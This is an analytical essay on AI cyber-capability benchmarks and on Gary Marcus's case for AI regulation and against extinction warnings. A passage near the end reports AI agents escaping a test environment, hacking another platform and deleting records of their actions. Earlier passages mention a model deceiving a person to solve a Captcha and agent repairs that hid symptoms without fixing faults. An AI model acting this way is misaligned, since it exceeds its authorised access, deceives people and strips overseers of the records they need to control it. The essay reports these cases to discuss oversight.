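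The calculation is rough because the agents in the original study did best on the easier flaws, which would take an expert less time, and because an input that crashes a program needs more work to become a usable attack. But the same method gives an answer that changes nearly fivefold within about a year, which is why Guo and colleagues wanted researchers to keep repeating marginal risk assessments.

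### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Defenders also need to reproduce flaws, so a high CyberGym score could be good news for them too. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, therefore built a harder test from 920 flaws in 139 projects. The agent has to find a flaw without any description, prove it is real, and repair it without breaking the program. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from Song's center, reported in June that the strongest agents could repair about 80 percent of flaws when someone pointed them out, and complete all three steps about 60 percent of the time. A small share of the repairs hid the symptom without fixing the underlying fault, so people still need to check them.

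AI agents are also getting better at attacks. In May, Berkeley RDI reported on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks, and said that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was "closing fast". In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model, the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27 to 59 percent, but most of the medium and hard tasks on real systems remained unsolved.

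The best evidence that defenders can benefit comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared those firms with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month did not change, although many more were disclosed.

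This supports a recommendation Guo and colleagues made about a year before Glasswing, that defenders should get access to new models first. It is weaker evidence against their forecast that attackers would gain more. Large technology firms can fix their products quickly, whereas a hospital has to wait for the fix and then install it. And in October 2026, *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described an unusually high number of serious incidents and newly discovered risks, many involving AI.

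### What the trend means for a policy that waits

Cybersecurity is an easy case for evidence-based policy because researchers can count flaws and grade answers automatically, yet even here the evidence went out of date within months. The model that scored 28 percent in late 2025 reached 67 percent when given more attempts, as a determined attacker would do, so the lower score might have led a legislator to think there was plenty of time. By the following June, the leading models were above 80 percent. A government that waited for that score before drafting a law would probably finish after newer models had made the score irrelevant.

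Policymakers could get around the delay by treating forecasts as evidence. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that economic policy already relies on forecasts, whereas health policy relies on controlled trials. Forecasts of AI capabilities can be reasonably accurate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one from early 2025 that predicted a score of 87 percent on a software engineering test by early 2026, when the leading models scored around 80 percent.

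The trend therefore favors continuous testing, mandatory disclosure and responses agreed in advance, the parts of Song's program that avoid delay. It counts against requiring strong evidence before regulating when a rule would take longer to write than the technology takes to change. Song has concentrated on testing. In *GPT-5.5-Cyber gets a real benchmark* (June 2026), Song congratulated OpenAI on its CyberGym progress and promoted her group's new Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory, which publicly tracks such scores so that policymakers and others learn of changes in time. The observatory does not yet have an agreed list of what governments should do when scores reach a given level.

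## Gary Marcus's published case for a pause and against extinction warnings

Gary Marcus has explained his position at much greater length than Song or Selman. He is a cognitive scientist who founded a machine learning company that Uber later bought, and he has long doubted that large language models will lead to AGI. Some of his readers were confused that he wanted to slow down a technology he considered overrated.

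### Dangerous without being intelligent

Marcus announced in a short post in March 2023 that he had signed the pause letter. He had not helped draft it and doubted some of the wording. He asked what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4" and how anyone would know, since OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's architecture or training data. The Future of Life Institute later suggested limiting the computation used in training, but that would still have depended on companies disclosing how much they used. He signed because he supported the letter's spirit, which he took to be caution until people better understood the risks and benefits.

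He gave his reasons in a second post that month, *The Open Letter Controversy*, after his tweet promoting the letter got more than five million views and a lot of criticism. He argued that large language models are unreliable and a very poor basis for getting facts right. He didn't think they were close to AGI, but he thought they could still "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were quickly releasing them to huge numbers of people, none of the top labs was remotely transparent, and governments had almost no rules in place.

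Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay he wrote just before the letter's planned release, that even a mediocre system could do great damage. He thought that power mattered more than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access, so a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He called the near-term danger "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, and gave the example of Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software. OpenAI had also observed a model tricking a person into solving a Captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. Marcus argued that criminals could use the same ability, and he cited a warning from the European police agency Europol about phishing, fraud and terrorist propaganda.

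Marcus's argument supports regulation better than it supports the pause. He was worried about models people were already using, including GPT-4, and six months without a successor would have left all of them online. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), he said the idea was to "take a little time", because society hadn't yet done the work to know what rules it needed. On that view, the pause was useful only if governments used it to write rules.

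### Hype, sponsors and feasibility

Some of the letter's harshest critics shared Marcus's low opinion of language models. VentureBeat quoted Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who said the letter "further fuels AI hype" and suspected that it would benefit the companies rather than society. The fullest version of this case is *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter he co-writes. The letter criticized careless releases but took OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 at face value, which the newsletter called "criti-hype", meaning criticism that makes a product sound more powerful than it is. Such criticism flatters the companies and gives them an excuse to keep their models closed to outside researchers.

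In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus called concerns about the letter's "hypey-ness" legitimate, but said they didn't undermine the need to rein in systems that companies were already releasing. He also pointed out that many signers worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones. He told critics on Twitter that he "didn't let perfect be the enemy of the good".

Other critics objected to the people behind the letter, especially Elon Musk. One reader of Marcus's first post thought it was hypocritical for labs that had fallen behind to want OpenAI to slow down. Marcus replied that people should judge the letter by its contents, and that most signers, including himself and Yoshua Bengio, had nothing to do with the Future of Life Institute. He thought the most important news was that people who weren't natural allies had agreed, such as he and Bengio, who were known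 for a heated debate in 2019.

Bengio was a poor example, because the institute said it had consulted him on the text. Marcus was still right that a sponsor's motives don't make an argument wrong. But that doesn't address Narayanan's complaint, which was about who would gain from the letter, whatever its sponsors wanted.

Critics also doubted that a pause could work. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin asked why its supporters weren't going through UNESCO or the Internet Governance Forum, and complained that they had ignored the European Union's AI legislation. Marcus had told Marketplace that biologists had voluntarily paused risky work such as cloning, though he said he was no expert on this. AI Snake Oil had already rejected that comparison because language models are much cheaper to build than cloning or nuclear programs, many people know how to build them, and a compressed one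 could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air.

Marcus himself didn't know whether the companies would agree to stop. His main reply was that doing nothing was the most foolish option, and that most critics hadn't proposed an alternative. But several had. Bryson proposed regulation and audits, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution proposed independent auditing of large models, and AI Snake Oil proposed product safety and consumer protection rules for each kind of application. Marcus soon called for much the same measures.

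### What he asked the Senate for

On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM, as Hendrix (2023) recorded in *Transcript*. He argued for a national or international agency to govern AI. The following month, Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, gave senators a more detailed list:

- Before a large-scale release, a company would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that its system is safe enough. Outside experts would review it and could demand more data or further safeguards, much as regulators do with new medicines. Small research releases would need little more than registration.
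- After release, auditors would check systems for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and independent scientists would be able to test them.
- Companies would need licenses, and would have to watermark their systems so that investigators could trace harm to its source. They would also be liable for some indirect harms, such as cybercrime by armies of bots.
- Companies would disclose what they trained their models on, and would use copyrighted work only if its owner had opted in.
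- Governments would pay for research on AI that can reason about human values, which he thought generative AI was badly suited to do.

Marcus's proposals do not include a pause. They mostly concern the release of AI systems, which fits his argument better than the letter's focus on training did. He acknowledged that the proposals have limits. When a senator asked about teenagers, he replied that he saw no immediate way to guarantee that chatbots were safe for them, so restricting access by age was worth considering.

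At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Congress could skip the agency and just let people sue. Marcus said that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. For example, nobody knew whether Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, also protected AI companies. He wanted both lawsuits and regulation. Marcus (2026) made the same argument in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, against investors who were using liability as a reason to avoid regulation. He noted that commercial aviation has both. By then, Hawley also supported both.

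### Why he left the extinction statement unsigned

Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, reported for the news agency AFP that Marcus did not sign the extinction statement, though the signature lists don't settle the question. He told her that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete. He was more worried that companies were building systems they couldn't control well, and that convincing fake images would help liars win elections. He also asked why signers who were building advanced AI were working on it at all if they really believed it might end humanity.

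His views were closer to the statement than this suggests. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he had written that nobody knew whether AI would kill everyone, but that the chance was "not 0%". He imagined terrorists using language models to help start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19. In June he told Jammot that someone might use AI to manipulate markets, Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute might escalate to nuclear war. Someone who believes this could easily rank AI alongside nuclear war, as the statement did. But Marcus doubted that anything like this would kill every human being.

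In May 2023, Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he and Geoffrey Hinton, who did sign the extinction statement, disagreed about whether neural networks understand the world, and probably about how close AGI was. But he agreed with "every word" of the worries Hinton had just described to the *New York Times*. Hinton feared that people would no longer be able to tell what was true, that nobody could stop bad actors from misusing AI, and that future systems might threaten humanity because they learn unexpected behavior from their data.

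Hinton and Marcus also wanted similar things done. Hinton hoped leading scientists would work together on controlling AI, and thought companies shouldn't scale it up further until they knew whether they could control it. Marcus had called for a neutral, nonprofit International Agency for AI in a TED talk and an article in *The Economist*. They differed more over timing, since Hinton worried about self-improving machines and Marcus did not see rapid self-improvement as an immediate possibility.

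### From *Taming Silicon Valley* to the White House accord

Over the next year, Marcus focused on how the companies behaved. Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, quotes the central complaint of his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, that AI companies expect citizens to bear the costs of misinformation and deepfake crime "without them paying a nickel". Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists an article he published the same day on how Musk, Altman and others "manipulate the public", eighteen months after he had defended a letter that Musk signed.

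In 2025 Marcus returned to the limits of scaling, the practice of improving models by giving them more data and computing power. He wrote in February that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. In September he linked in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, to his *New York Times* essay, in which he wrote that scaling had produced neither AGI nor AI that people could trust. In a conversation for the World Science Festival, he similarly explained that more data would help models better approximate how people use words, but that this wasn't enough for AGI.

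By May 2026 Marcus was also complaining about the quality of proposed laws, writing in Fortune with two co-authors that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and "no good test for any of them".

That September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television host Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told Cooper not to worry about that scenario. He argued that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every person. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was the best attempt, but found it unconvincing on this point.

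Nello Cristianini had made much the same objection to the extinction statement. The objection is strong against anyone confident of extinction by 2030, but less persuasive as a reason to dismiss the risk over a longer period, because people can lose to a much more capable opponent without foreseeing how.

Marcus also argued that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever someone said AI would kill everyone. His examples of the Doomers' talent for publicity included the pause letter, which he had signed and promoted. His argument was very similar to Narayanan's 2023 prediction that the letter would benefit the companies. The causal claim is hard to test, because rapid technical progress also gave investors a reason to put in money.

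Marcus was still worried about harm. In October, Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he expected AI to cost lives and thought the White House's reliance on self-policing left infrastructure vulnerable. This is consistent with his rejection of extinction warnings, since he had said in 2023 that many people could die without humanity being wiped out. He had also called for more than self-regulation in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (PBS News, 2026), an interview from the day technology executives met President Trump. Tom Wheeler of Brookings similarly objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord Trump announced lets companies decide the scope of their own oversight.

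### His forecasts and the record

Anyone who relied on Marcus's 2023 descriptions of language models to predict what AI would do by 2026 would have guessed far too low. He called the models shallow and agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that they were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026. Scores on Song's CyberGym test had already risen steeply by then. Marcus's narrower claim, that scaling alone won't produce AGI, could still prove right.

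In Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, a PBS interview from August 2026, Marcus agreed that AI systems were getting stronger. He said that language models were no longer their only core technology, and that developers had added loops that make the systems repeat a task until they get it right. This is a partial defense of his position, because these additions may explain some of the progress. But people use the whole system, which has become much more capable.

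His warnings about weak oversight have held up much better. The interview was about an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI platform. Some of them tried to delete records of their actions. Marcus read out a message in which one system described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". He said that OpenAI should have had software to detect such messages and that its monitoring fell short of normal cybersecurity practice. He wanted standards that companies must keep updating, as in finance, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

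He also used the incident to argue that the agents are "not actually that smart", because a developer can't just tell them not to steal credentials and expect them to understand. The message he read out fits this poorly, because a system that describes its own action as probably unauthorized has processed the restriction at some level and gone ahead anyway. This is still unreliable behavior, but it differs from getting facts wrong, and a more capable system could do it too.

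Marcus's forecasts of specific harms have a mixed record. He told Marketplace that fake news stories would make the 2024 election a "train wreck." The result was clear and the losing candidate accepted it, though Marcus had also said that misinformation is difficult to measure. AI Snake Oil had argued that disinformation was easy to produce but hard to spread, which may be why the effect was smaller than he feared.

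Marcus's predictions about security were more accurate. In a May 2023 interview with CTech (2023), he predicted more cybercrime and said that bots writing code without understanding security would create "a bunch of security holes". By October 2026, he could point to a wave of hacks that some people called "Black October" (*Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, 2026). But his explanation was only partly right. He had expected incompetent programming by bots to cause the trouble, but AI systems had also become very good at finding and exploiting flaws that people had left in software.

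### What he thinks he got right

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) reviewed his predictions from August 2023. He had said that generative AI might be a financial dud, that OpenAI would lose its lead because its rivals used similar methods and data, and that price wars would follow. Three years later, he wrote, prices were lower, competition was stronger and profits "remain elusive". The near-tie between OpenAI and Anthropic on CyberGym is consistent with his claim about competition.

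He also claimed to have been right about unreliability, and cited studies in which companies got little return on their AI spending. The studies are weak evidence of unreliability, because a company can fail to profit from a tool that works. He acknowledged an argument that things were improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. In the same post, he suggested that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a large Microsoft outage that week. Microsoft said that AI did not cause the outage, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

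Three days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* that the AI bubble seemed to have popped. Technology stocks had fallen sharply, and Oracle was down about 61 percent since he had declared "peak bubble" the year before. But the fall coincided with a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom Trump then intervened to reinstate, so it's too early to credit the forecast.

Marcus has said less about what he got wrong. When the journalist Casey Newton criticized AI skeptics, and Marcus in particular, Marcus conceded in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that some of Newton's essay was "dead-on" but called it one of Newton's most poorly considered. In September 2025, a headline in Marcus's newsletter described AI as going "pretty much as I expected". He has been more cautious about jobs. Futurism summarized his April 2026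 Fortune article as a strong case that AI wouldn't take people's jobs anytime soon, and in October he wrote that the effects on employment had been more modest than some people expected.

Marcus's case for regulation requires only that companies release AI systems widely, can't fully control them, and face few rules. These conditions can hold for weak or strong models, so his case doesn't depend on the capability forecasts. They matter more with strong models, since an unsupervised agent that can break into other companies is more dangerous than a chatbot that makes up facts.

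Marcus's confidence that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 depends more on the forecasts. One of his reasons is that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but he has underestimated the speed of progress before. His other reason, that nobody has explained how a superintelligence would kill every human, would still apply if superintelligence arrived early.
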